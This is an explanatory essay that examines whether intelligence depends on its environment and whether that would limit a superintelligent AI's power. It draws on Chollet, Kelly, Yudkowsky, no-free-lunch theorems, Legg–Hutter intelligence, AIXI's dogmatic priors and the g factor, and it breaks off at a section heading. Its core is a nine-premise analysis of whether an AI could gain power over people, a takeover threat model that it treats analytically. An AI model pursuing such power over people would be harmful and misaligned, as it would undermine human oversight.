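# Is intelligence tied to its environment, and would that limit the power of AI?

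## What does it mean to say that intelligence is situated?

According to the situated view, intelligence exists only relative to particular environments, bodies and problems. A person, an octopus and a chess program each deal well with a certain range of situations, and we can't say which is the most intelligent without specifying the situation. Much of the worry about AI depends on the opposite assumption, that one mind can be smarter than another in general. People who fear a machine that outdoes humanity at everything suppose that it could have far more of this general intelligence than any person. If the situated view is right, their fear is based on a false assumption.

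Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence and called the concept "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*.

### Terms

Some of the disagreement is about what the words mean. An environment is whatever an agent acts on and gets observations and results from, such as a game, a market or a kitchen. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) propose defining intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The broader the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.

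Their definition builds on two older ones. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they took to include every environment a computer could in principle simulate. In 2019, François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its experience and what it knew at the start. A program with a huge store of ready-made skills could score well on Legg and Hutter's measure but badly on Chollet's if it learned new skills slowly. For a dispute about real machines, the relevant sense of general intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a broad range of tasks that occur in the actual world, which is a much narrower range than Legg and Hutter's.

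Capability is what a system can do on a given kind of task. Power is the ability to change one's environment as one wants, even against opposition. A chess engine is extremely capable at chess but has no power over anything beyond the board.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that far outdoes people's cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". This definition covers performance in each domain, but not power. To make a claim about power, we also need the idea of an across-the-board advantage, which means being ahead of one's rivals in every domain that matters for getting and keeping power.

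### Chollet's essay

Chollet's "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017) argues against an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965 and that philosophers now call the singularity hypothesis. As Thorstad states it, artificial agents gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, the improvement accelerates, and they soon become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who made them. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

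Chollet thinks the story goes wrong at the start because it treats intelligence as a property of a brain on its own. In a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*François Chollet*), he said this treats intelligence like the height of a building, which can be measured without looking at anything around it. He said intelligence emerges from the interaction of a brain, a body and an environment, and can't be defined if any of the three is missing.

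He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, a result about averages over all possible problems. He also imagined a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus on the sea floor. It might not survive more than a few days, he said, because it comes with built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head. He argued that upbringing matters as much as anatomy, because children who grow up outside human culture never acquire language properly, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned one small language and never seen writing. From this he inferred that a superhuman brain in a human body today would probably achieve no more than a smart person does, and he added that very clever people do not rule the world.

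Chollet argues against an intelligence explosion by pointing to bottlenecks. Speeding up a factory's conveyor belt does not raise output if the other machines cannot keep up, and he thinks the same is true of brains. Most human problem-solving already happens outside individual brains, in books, computers and institutions. Science is the closest observable thing to a self-improving superhuman intelligence, and he says its output grows only linearly while the resources it consumes grow exponentially. He cited work by Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of discoveries over the past century or more and found that the ratings stayed roughly flat over time.

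The claim that remains is narrower than the title. Chollet said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that recursive self-improvement is real, that any problem-solving process can be sped up, and that something like an explosion of ability within a single specialty is probably possible to some extent. The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a middle position in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that intelligence alone rarely explains one person's influence on history. But he thought scientific progress has been accelerating, and that simulating even average people, in larger numbers and at higher speed, would accelerate it further. The flat line doesn't settle their disagreement. It suggests that discoveries get harder as a field matures, which is a reason to expect diminishing returns, but it comes from a world where each additional researcher takes decades to raise and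 train.

In a recent post, quoted by the blogger Towell in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, which gains little once the ball is nearly round. This differs from his 2017 claim, since a ratio is a number and can rank minds. In the newer version, he denies that there is much room above the human level. He also leaves speed and memory out of the ratio, arguing that people can get most of these advantages from external tools. Towell objects that a notebook can store 500 variables but doesn't let anyone think about all 500 at once. That seems a fair point about notebooks. Towell also argues that people failed for decades to predict the shapes of proteins because the problem does not fit into human working memory, but this is a conjecture.

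### Kelly's five claims

In 2017 Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, made a broader argument against the same idea. His essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, lists five assumptions behind the expectation of a superhuman AI and gives a counter-claim to each.

Kelly's first claim is that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and a squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns, which no person could do. His second claim is that people do not have general-purpose minds and that AIs will not either. He cites the engineering rule that you cannot optimise everything at once. After two centuries of industry, machines as a group can outdo every human physical feat, but no single machine outperforms an average person at everything that person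 does.

His third claim is that the material a computer runs on affects what it can do in real time. In theory any computer can carry out any computation, given unlimited memory and time, but real machines have limited amounts of both. Kelly concludes that human-like thought would need something like human tissue, and that having a child would be cheaper than building it. If he is right, silicon minds will be strange but not necessarily weak, and Kelly regards their strangeness as their main asset.

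The fourth claim is that no dimension of intelligence is infinite. Temperature and speed have limits, so reason presumably has one too, and Kelly asks what evidence there is that this limit isn't close to the human level. He also reported in 2017 that the AI experts he asked had no metric by which machine intelligence was then growing exponentially. But AI could be worrying without being infinitely intelligent, a point Yudkowsky made in his reply for MIRI by noting that a supernova isn't infinitely hot either.

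Last, Kelly holds that intelligence is only one factor in progress, and he calls the contrary belief "thinkism". Reading and reflection alone will not reveal how cells age, because somebody has to run the experiments and cells take time to age. Simulations help to pick out promising experiments, but they are fast only because they leave things out. This is probably his best argument, and it is independent of the other four. Kelly ends by saying he could be wrong. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI above zero, compares it to an asteroid strike, and supports work on making AI friendly.

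### Three theses that come apart

Both essays combine three claims, each of which could be true even if the others are false. The no-scale thesis is that minds cannot all be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. The specialist thesis is that every mind, including the human mind, is specialized for its environment. The power thesis is that more intelligence does not bring proportionally more power.

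Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend the no-scale thesis. They imagine a list of every type of task, a weight for each, and a formula that turns a system's results into one score. For any formula that gives a score of 3.56, another that is about as plausible gives a very different score. Yet they do not deny that some minds are broader than others. Two minds might each be able to learn almost anything, with one quicker at languages and the other at geometry, and no fact would settle which is more intelligent. Neither would be a narrow specialist, and either could still use its abilities to gain power.

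Suppose we rank two minds by a weighted sum of their scores on various tasks, with every weight positive. If each mind leads on some tasks, the ranking is arbitrary because it depends on the weights we choose. If one mind leads on every task, it ranks higher under any weights. So the absence of a scale makes some pairs of minds incomparable, but it doesn't rule out a machine that beats people at everything, and Kelly goes too far when he calls "smarter than humans" meaningless. Bostrom's definition compares minds domain by domain, so its meaning is clear enough without a scale. Machines may or may not ever meet that definition, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to go on combining superhuman strengths with gaps that few people have.

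Chess programs show that the specialist thesis can be true when the other two are false. A program that only plays chess is as specialised as a mind can be, but ratings rank such programs on one scale, and the stronger program wins. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) applies a strong form of the specialist thesis to people. It argues that evolution fitted people to a small set of tasks, and that they overrate their own generality because they cannot perceive what they are bad at. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, who is good at chess only by human standards, since an easily written program beats him.

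Even so, Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues propose that the field aim for an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do, and can also do useful things they cannot. They reason that humanity is useful without being general, so an AI could be too. LeCun denies that general intelligence exists and still wants to build such machines, so the specialist thesis alone should not reassure anyone.

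The power thesis could hold even if the other two were false, so that minds did fall on one scale and some were fully general. In Kelly's example, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Their power would lag behind their intelligence because it also depends on equipment, time and other people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", likewise expect major but not extreme effects.

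The power thesis conflicts with the no-scale thesis because "proportionally" presupposes that intelligence can be measured. Someone who denies that intelligence has a scale cannot also say that power grows more slowly than intelligence. One can avoid the conflict by restating the power thesis in terms of capabilities, as the claim that large gains in what a system can do bring smaller gains in power because other things run short. The restated thesis may still offer little reassurance. In the reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky guessed that making AI researchers think a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fifty times. That gain would be far less than proportional, but it would still transform the field.

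### The argument in steps

The full case against a dangerous superintelligence needs more than these three theses. In its strongest form it has nine premises.

1. No mind does well in every possible environment, and a mind that does well in one has built-in assumptions that fit it.
2. Minds differ in many separate abilities, and no single scale ranks them.
3. In many real settings a simple rule that suits the setting does as well as more thinking, or better.
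4. Acting on the world takes a body or other equipment that suits the environment, and thinking does not supply it.
5. What a mind learns in one field carries over only weakly to others, in people and in AI systems alike.
6. Breadth costs performance, so a system built for everything loses to a specialist in each field.
7. Much of the knowledge that brings practical success comes only from acting in a particular place, and an AI cannot get enough of it from human text.
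8. More intelligence does not bring proportionally more power, either among people or between species.
9. To gain power over people, an AI would need an across-the-board advantage.

Conclusion: AI systems will not gain power over people by being more intelligent than they are.

Premises 1 to 7 support but do not prove the claim that no AI will have an advantage in every domain, and some are weaker than others. Premise 1, for instance, covers environments that nobody will ever meet, where failure does a mind no harm. Premise 8 is meant to support the conclusion even if an AI gets far ahead in most domains. The argument also depends heavily on premise 9, which usually goes unstated. Kelly claims that no one entity will do everything better than people, then dismisses a takeover as a myth without arguing that the second follows from the first. If an AI could gain power with a lead in only a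 few domains, premises 1 to 7 could all be true and the conclusion still false.

### The reply

Opponents of the argument grant that no mind works independently of its surroundings, but they claim that the ability to learn new things and apply them to new problems is itself general, and that this ability gives a mind its power. Natural selection didn't prepare people for driving, flying or a vacuum, yet they drive and fly routinely and have walked on the Moon, where, as Yudkowsky wrote for MIRI, past experience is still a guide to the future. He sees no sharp line between a Go program, a person and a still more capable learner, each of which can master a wider class of problems than the one before. He also points out that AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, taught itself Go from scratch in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. Hassabis goes further, claiming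 that the human brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. Both sides accept that a mind needs some experience of an environment before it does well there, but they disagree about how much. Yudkowsky objects that Chollet moves from "some" to "a lot" without an argument. If an AI needed three days to learn to control an octopus's body, for example, its dependence on that body would have delayed it by only three days.

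## Can any mind be intelligent in every environment?

The first premise of the case against superintelligence is that no mind does well in every possible environment. Mathematicians have proved several versions of this, called no-free-lunch theorems. Chollet relied on one in 2017 when he wrote that no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems, and he concluded that "general" intelligence does not exist. The theorem is sound, but it rests on a particular kind of average, and it is not obvious that this average has much to do with the problems people and machines face.

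### The theorem

David Wolpert proved the best-known version in 1996. In his setting, a learner sees some inputs with their correct labels, each 0 or 1, and has to guess the labels of inputs it has not seen. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that every learner averages 50% accuracy on the unseen inputs when all possible labellings are weighted equally. In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a companion theorem about optimisation, the search for the best option among many, which shows that whatever an algorithm gains on one class of problems, it loses on another.

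With three inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, there are eight possible worlds, few enough to check by hand. A learner sees the first two labels and guesses the third. If it sees 1 and 1, only the worlds 110 and 111 are left, and any guess is right in one and wrong in the other. The same is true for every other pair of labels. The table compares a learner that copies the second label with one that guesses the opposite.

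| World | Copy the second label | Guess the opposite | Equal weights | Laplace's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 001 | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 010 | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 011 | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 100 | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 101 | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 110 | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 111 | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 |

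With equal weights, each learner is right half the time. A cleverer rule would do no better, because in this collection of worlds the first two labels carry no information about the third.

Another version of the theorem, which Goldblum and colleagues credit to Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, doesn't use an average. For every learner, there is some task that it will very probably do badly but that another learner would do perfectly. This shows that no mind succeeds everywhere, however we weight the worlds. But that is a weak claim, since one contrived task for each learner is enough to make it true.

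### Laplace's rule of succession

The last column of the table comes from a rule that Yudkowsky used in his reply for MIRI. Take a coin with an unknown bias, and suppose that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next flip is heads:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, the chance of heads is 1/2. After four heads and no tails, the chance of tails is 1/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, the chance of heads is about 2/3.

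We can treat the three labels in the table as three flips, with 1 for heads. The probability of 111 is 1/2 for the first flip, times 2/3 for the second, times 3/4 for the third, which makes 1/4. The probability of 110 is 1/2 times 2/3 times 1/4, or 1/12. With these weights, the learner that copies the second label is right two times in three, and the learner that guesses the opposite is right one time in three. We have changed only our assumption about which worlds are likely, not the learners.

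Yudkowsky replies to Chollet that the equal weights don't describe the actual world. Someone who believed in them would see a thousand heads in a row and still put the next flip at 50–50, because a thousand heads followed by tails has the same weight as a thousand heads followed by another. The actual world has regularities, such as an electron having the same charge today as it had yesterday. Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who considers citing the theorem to show the limits of AI a bad sign.

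Laplace's rule loses very little accuracy because of its assumption. If the coin is fair, its estimates are a little off at first but soon settle near 50%. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is right from the start on a coin with exactly that bias, but Laplace's rule gets to roughly three quarters within a dozen flips and close to 73% after a couple of hundred. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, the estimates from Laplace's rule approach 7%, while the fixed rule's estimate stays at 73%.

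Yudkowsky uses this to rank methods of prediction informally from less to more general. The fixed rule does well with one coin, and Laplace's rule does well with any coin whose flips are independent. But if the flips repeat the cycle heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule only settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person spots the cycle and predicts every flip. The most general method is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that no real machine can carry out. It considers every sequence a computer could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The ranking assumes a world with patterns. Each method does well in a wider range of such worlds than the one before, so one method can be more general than another even though none is universal.

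The same arithmetic applies to Chollet's octopus. A brain with strong expectations about its body might never adjust them, like the fixed rule, or it might be like a Laplace learner that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. That learner's first estimate is 73/100, the same as the fixed rule's, but it changes with experience. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, the estimate falls to about 13% after a thousand more flips and below 8% after ten thousand. Built-in assumptions can therefore slow a mind's adjustment to a new environment without preventing it. Yudkowsky grants that it would take an experiment to find out which of the two describes the human motor cortex.

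### Whether different fields share the same kind of pattern

Even in a world with patterns, each field would need its own kind of learner if the patterns in medicine had nothing in common with those in finance or language. Chollet would then be right in practice. Goldblum and colleagues looked for something that fields share and proposed simplicity.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of flips. Fewer than one random string in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. So when the no-free-lunch theorem gives every possible dataset the same weight, nearly all the weight goes to data with no pattern, from which no one can learn.

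Real data are different. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of various table and image datasets, and in most cases the result was far shorter than a plain list of the labels. Random labels could almost never be compressed that much. They then took tables on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained a network designed for images on the result. The network did well even though the tables have no spatial layout for it to exploit, and a bound on its error, based on the simplicity of what it had learned, was close to the actual error.

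Language models also favour simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas and measured the probability that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, assigned to each one. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas grew longer, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly. GPT-2, an earlier model, favoured simple sequences even with random settings, before any training, and training strengthened this preference.

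They also answer the worry that someone must still pick the right learner for each problem. Suppose a program tries 100 million models on 20,000 examples and keeps the most accurate one. With more than 99% probability, that model's error rate on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on those examples. A procedure that chooses among specialists in this way is a single, fairly general learner.

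Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems should play no part in debates about what to build into a learner. That may go slightly too far, since a learner with no preferences learns nothing. Their datasets are also not a fair sample of the world's problems, because people tend to collect a dataset when they suspect that something in it is predictable. And the networks learned each table from scratch, so the experiments support the claim that one method of learning suits many fields, but they don't show that knowledge of one field helps in another. Goldblum and colleagues also note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, does a fixed amount of computation for each input and fails at some simple problems that require repeated steps.

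An essay on the blog The Intrinsic Perspective, first published in 2017, concedes that the no-free-lunch theorem covers all possible problems, however unlikely, and so proposes a looser principle. It argues that no single mind could be best at everything, just as no organism could resist heat better than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than any other bacterium and hunt better than a pack of orcas. A reader replied that the theorem has not stopped people from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. There may be a frontier beyond which every gain in one ability means a loss in another, but people could be a long way inside it. The logic of this objection seems right. Because the looser principle is not a theorem, it needs evidence about where the frontier lies. A later note to the essay stands by the principle but admits that individual AI systems now do well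 at many tasks, and predicts human-level "general" AI within a lifetime.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

If equal weights are the wrong ones, it is natural to ask which weights are right. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed an answer and built a definition of intelligence on it. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within the limit. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the simplest environments have the most weight.

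There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter weighted them by simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation of the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58, which an intelligence test would mark wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the principle as a foundation for the measure.

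Some of the measure's results are reasonable. Deep Blue, the IBM computer built for chess, scores very low because chess is only one environment with a small weight, and it is useless in the others. It ranks below a crude program that only keeps a table of which action has led to reward after each observation. Legg and Hutter also suspect that people might not score very high, since much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. They reply to the no-free-lunch theorem that it does not apply, because they do not weight all environments equally.

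An example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose agent X expects a reward of 0.9 in environment A and 0.2 in environment B, while agent Y expects 0.3 in A and 0.8 in B. If K is 1 for A and 3 for B, the weights are 1/2 and 1/8.

- X scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.475.
- Y scores 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.25.

Now swap the two values of K, so that B is the simpler environment.

- X scores 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.2125.
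- Y scores 0.3 × 1/8 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4375.

X was well ahead and is now well behind, although neither agent has changed.

Such a swap is possible because the length of a program depends on its language. Legg and Hutter measure K on a chosen "reference machine", in effect a programming language, and a language with a built-in command for environment B makes B's program short. The invariance theorem limits this effect. Any general-purpose language can run programs from any other through a translator, so changing the language alters K by at most the length of a translator, which is the same for all environments. In the example, though, a shift of two bits was enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem in 2007 but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple reference machines.

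### Bad priors

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that the problem is significant, undermining Hutter's own earlier work. They studied AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had designed and that no computer could run. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, updates those weights based on what it observes and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI gets the top score on the Legg–Hutter measure by construction, as long as both use the same reference machine.

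Leike and Hutter's main construction is the "dogmatic prior". A prior is a learner's starting assumptions about which environments are likely. For any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter choose a reference machine whose prior puts about 99% of the weight on one environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the agent gets zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.

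With this prior, AIXI is 99% sure that departing from the policy leads to hell, so any departure has an expected value below 0.01. As long as the policy's own expected value is above 0.01, AIXI follows it. Because it never departs, it never finds out that departing wouldn't lead to hell. Its 99% confidence doesn't change, since everything it sees fits the special environment exactly as well as the normal ones.

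An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the ordinary measure. If we keep the ordinary AIXI and instead choose a measure that disadvantages it, AIXI can score almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. Any policy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, scores very close to the maximum under some choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

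The invariance theorem does limit how many extra mistakes a bad prior causes in prediction, because a program that only predicts the next item in a fixed sequence sees each item whether or not it guessed correctly. But an agent that acts sees only the consequences of what it does. Leike and Hutter give the example of a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit. If AIXI's prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets every third bit right, AIXI gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get about half.

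Requiring short translators is not a very good way to exclude the rigged machines. With the threshold at 0.01, running the ordinary machine on the rigged one takes only seven extra bits. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends largely on the length of the policy, which can also be short. Leike and Hutter think we should regard such machines as unnatural, but Markus Müller's attempt to define which machines are natural failed, and nobody they cite had found another way.

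With extra exploration, an agent can, on average over time, approach the best possible results whatever its reference machine. But it must then take actions that it has good reason to think are disastrous. Leike and Hutter note that in environments where the agent can always recover from a mistake, a sufficiently patient agent ends up doing well without extra exploration.

This result strongly supports the situated view, because the most ambitious attempt to rank all minds on one scale, without reference to any particular world, needs a choice of weights that the mathematics does not supply. It doesn't imply that a mind with sensible weights would be weak. An adversary chooses the dogmatic prior, whereas evolution and training on real data both tend to remove expectations that repeatedly prove wrong. For real agents, the worry is probably a false belief that they never have occasion to test,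 and people have such beliefs too.

### Bennett's objection to software minds

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) argues that AIXI's trouble is a symptom of a mistake that runs through AI research. Researchers speak of an intelligent program as a mind that happens to occupy a machine, much as Descartes thought of the soul and the body. But a program does nothing until an interpreter runs it, and the same program behaves differently under a different interpreter. If f1 is the program, f2 the interpreter and f3 the world, then success depends on f3(f2(f1)), so we cannot credit it to f1 alone.

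This is correct, but it doesn't seem to limit what AI can do. People who worry about a powerful AI are thinking of a program running on a computer. Engineers choose the program and the hardware together and can test the combination.

Bennett proposes treating the mind as part of its environment. He starts from a finite vocabulary, the set of facts that a particular body or computer can express. A task is a set of situations together with the correct responses. After seeing some correct responses, a learner should choose, from all the policies that fit them, the one that rules out the fewest possibilities. Bennett calls this property weakness. He prefers it to simplicity because it depends on what a policy does, while simplicity depends on the language used to write the policy down. He argues that, for a fixed vocabulary, no other criterion needs fewer examples.

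The argument assumes that every task in the vocabulary is equally likely. Bennett defends this by arguing that any other assumption would make the environment favour some goals over others. But equal weights were the weak point of the no-free-lunch argument, and impartiality isn't enough to justify them here either, because any actual animal or machine meets some tasks far more often than others. Bennett infers that advanced AI will be safer and more limited than theorists suppose. The limit he describes comes from the vocabulary, because a system can't use a distinction that its body or hardware can't express. He also observes that extra intelligence is no use for some purposes, and would probably not improve a person's driving. Neither point establishes how high the limit is for a machine with many sensors and a lot of memory.

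### Chollet's measure of learning

Legg and Hutter count only results. They wrote that they do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table of precomputed answers. Chollet's 2019 definition, by contrast, counts how efficiently a system learns. He calls this skill-acquisition efficiency and measures it over a stated scope of tasks. In outline, the formula is:

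intelligence = average over the tasks in scope of (skill gained × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test goes beyond what the system met in training. It is zero if the training already contained the answers. Priors are any useful knowledge that designers or evolution built into the system, and experience is what the system has taken in since.

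Suppose two programs both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first started with 1 unit of built-in knowledge and needed 2 units of experience, so it scores 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. The second started with the same knowledge but needed 11 units of experience, so it scores 0.6 / 12 = 0.05. In this invented example, the programs perform equally well, but the first scores four times as high for intelligence. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are an attempt to test for this kind of efficiency.

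The definition avoids the no-free-lunch theorem because its scope is a chosen set of problems rather than all possible ones. It leaves the choice of scope open, much as Legg and Hutter left the choice of reference machine open. Goldfeder and colleagues object that a measure with a restricted scope should not be used to call anything general. They point out that Chollet himself describes human intelligence as general only "in a limited sense", though he is at least explicit about the limit.

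A low score on Chollet's measure is little reassurance that a system's power will be limited. The system could need far more examples than a person to learn a task and still end up better at it than people are. Its power depends on the skill it has, not on how efficiently it learned.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In the public exchange of December 2025, as The Decoder reported it, LeCun argued that "general intelligence" is only a name for human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He said people's sense of being general is an illusion. As evidence, he said that people are bad at chess because they can't search quickly through possible moves or hold enough of them in memory.

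Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the no-free-lunch theorem's practical lesson that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it is learning. He uses "general" to mean able in theory to learn anything computable, like a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. He regards human brains as approximate Turing machines, and also foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. On chess, he found it more remarkable that people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

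In section 2 of their paper, Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, deny that they have confused anything. They separate two claims for human generality. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, walking and abstract thought. The other is that human intelligence can specialise in any task, from medicine to plumbing. They argue that both claims are circular, because people who make them define generality by what humans can do and then conclude that humans have it. They also doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, and say that even if they were, real brains could still solve only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

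Simple counting proves Goldfeder and colleagues right that people can learn only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". A panel of 100 switches has 2^100 settings, so writing down an arbitrary rule that answers yes or no for each setting takes 2^100 bits, or about 160 billion billion gigabytes. No brain or existing computer could learn most of these rules. But almost all of them are patternless, like the random strings in Goldblum and colleagues' argument, and nobody would ever need to learn one. To conclude that human intelligence is "not general in any meaningful way", Goldfeder and colleagues would also have to show that people fail at a large share of the problems that matter in the actual world. Chess is one such failure, and they mention echolocation as another. These are fair examples, although people have built chess computers and sonar.

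Hassabis's argument from Turing machines doesn't prove as much as he needs it to. An ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine and can run any program that fits in its memory, but that doesn't make it intelligent, because someone still has to find the program. A system that could learn anything in unlimited time might learn nothing useful in a century. The 747 is better evidence for his view. Evolution never selected people for their ability to design airliners, yet they learned to do it by working in groups over generations, within the limits of memory and attention that Goldfeder and colleagues describe.

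## Can minds be ranked on a single scale?

The second premise of the case against superintelligence is that minds differ in many separate abilities and can't be ranked on a single scale. Psychologists have argued about this for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on the others, and he proposed that a single "general intelligence" lay behind all the scores. In the past few years researchers have found the same pattern in AI models, usually in a stronger form.

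### The general factor in people

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on two mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. The table gives invented figures for four tests.

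| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Factor analysis tests whether one hidden variable could account for the whole table. Each test has a "loading", which is its correlation with the hidden variable. If two tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings, so we can calculate the loadings from the correlations. For vocabulary, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of its loading, so the loading is 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for memory. These loadings reproduce all six correlations. For example, 0.6 × 0.5 gives the 0.30 between puzzles and memory. Real tables never fit this neatly, so software looks for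 the loadings that come closest.

The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance (the spread of people's scores) on that test that the factor accounts for. Here the four squares average 0.435, so the factor accounts for 43.5% of the variance. In real data the general factor, or g, usually accounts for 40 to 50%. The rest reflects narrower abilities, peculiarities of single tests and chance.

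Many studies of AI use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance, called the first component. For the table above, the first component captures about 57% of the variance. This is higher than the other method's figure because it includes some variance specific to individual tests. The gap between the two methods is largest when there are only a few tests. Even with four unrelated tests, the first component would capture at least a quarter of the variance.

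Different sets of tests yield nearly the same general factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites work in which psychologists built sets of tests independently, and the general factors from them correlated at more than 0.95. Researchers have also reported a general factor in mice.

### One cause or many

The g factor describes how people differ from one another. If better schools added ten points to everyone's score on every test, the correlations between tests would not change, and neither would the factor. A population of people with identical abilities would have no g factor, however well they could think. A person's g score is therefore a position relative to the other people who took the tests. Nobody has measured g as an absolute quantity, the way one can measure brain volume. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric g", the statistical pattern, from "psychological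 g", a single capacity that would cause the pattern.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that the pattern could arise without any such capacity. If the mind has 100 independent processes and each test draws on a random 50, two tests will share about 25, and their correlation will be about 25/50, or 0.5. Psychologists find correlations close to that, yet in a set of ten tests, probably no single process would be common to all. According to a newer theory, mutualism, abilities help one another grow. For instance, a child with a wide vocabulary reads more easily, and reading widens the vocabulary.

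Correlations alone can't show which account is right. If Thomson was right, there is no single quantity we could raise to make a person better at everything. But someone in whom most of the 100 processes work well would still beat most people on most tests, so one mind could be broadly better than another without a single quantity behind the difference.

### The same pattern in AI models

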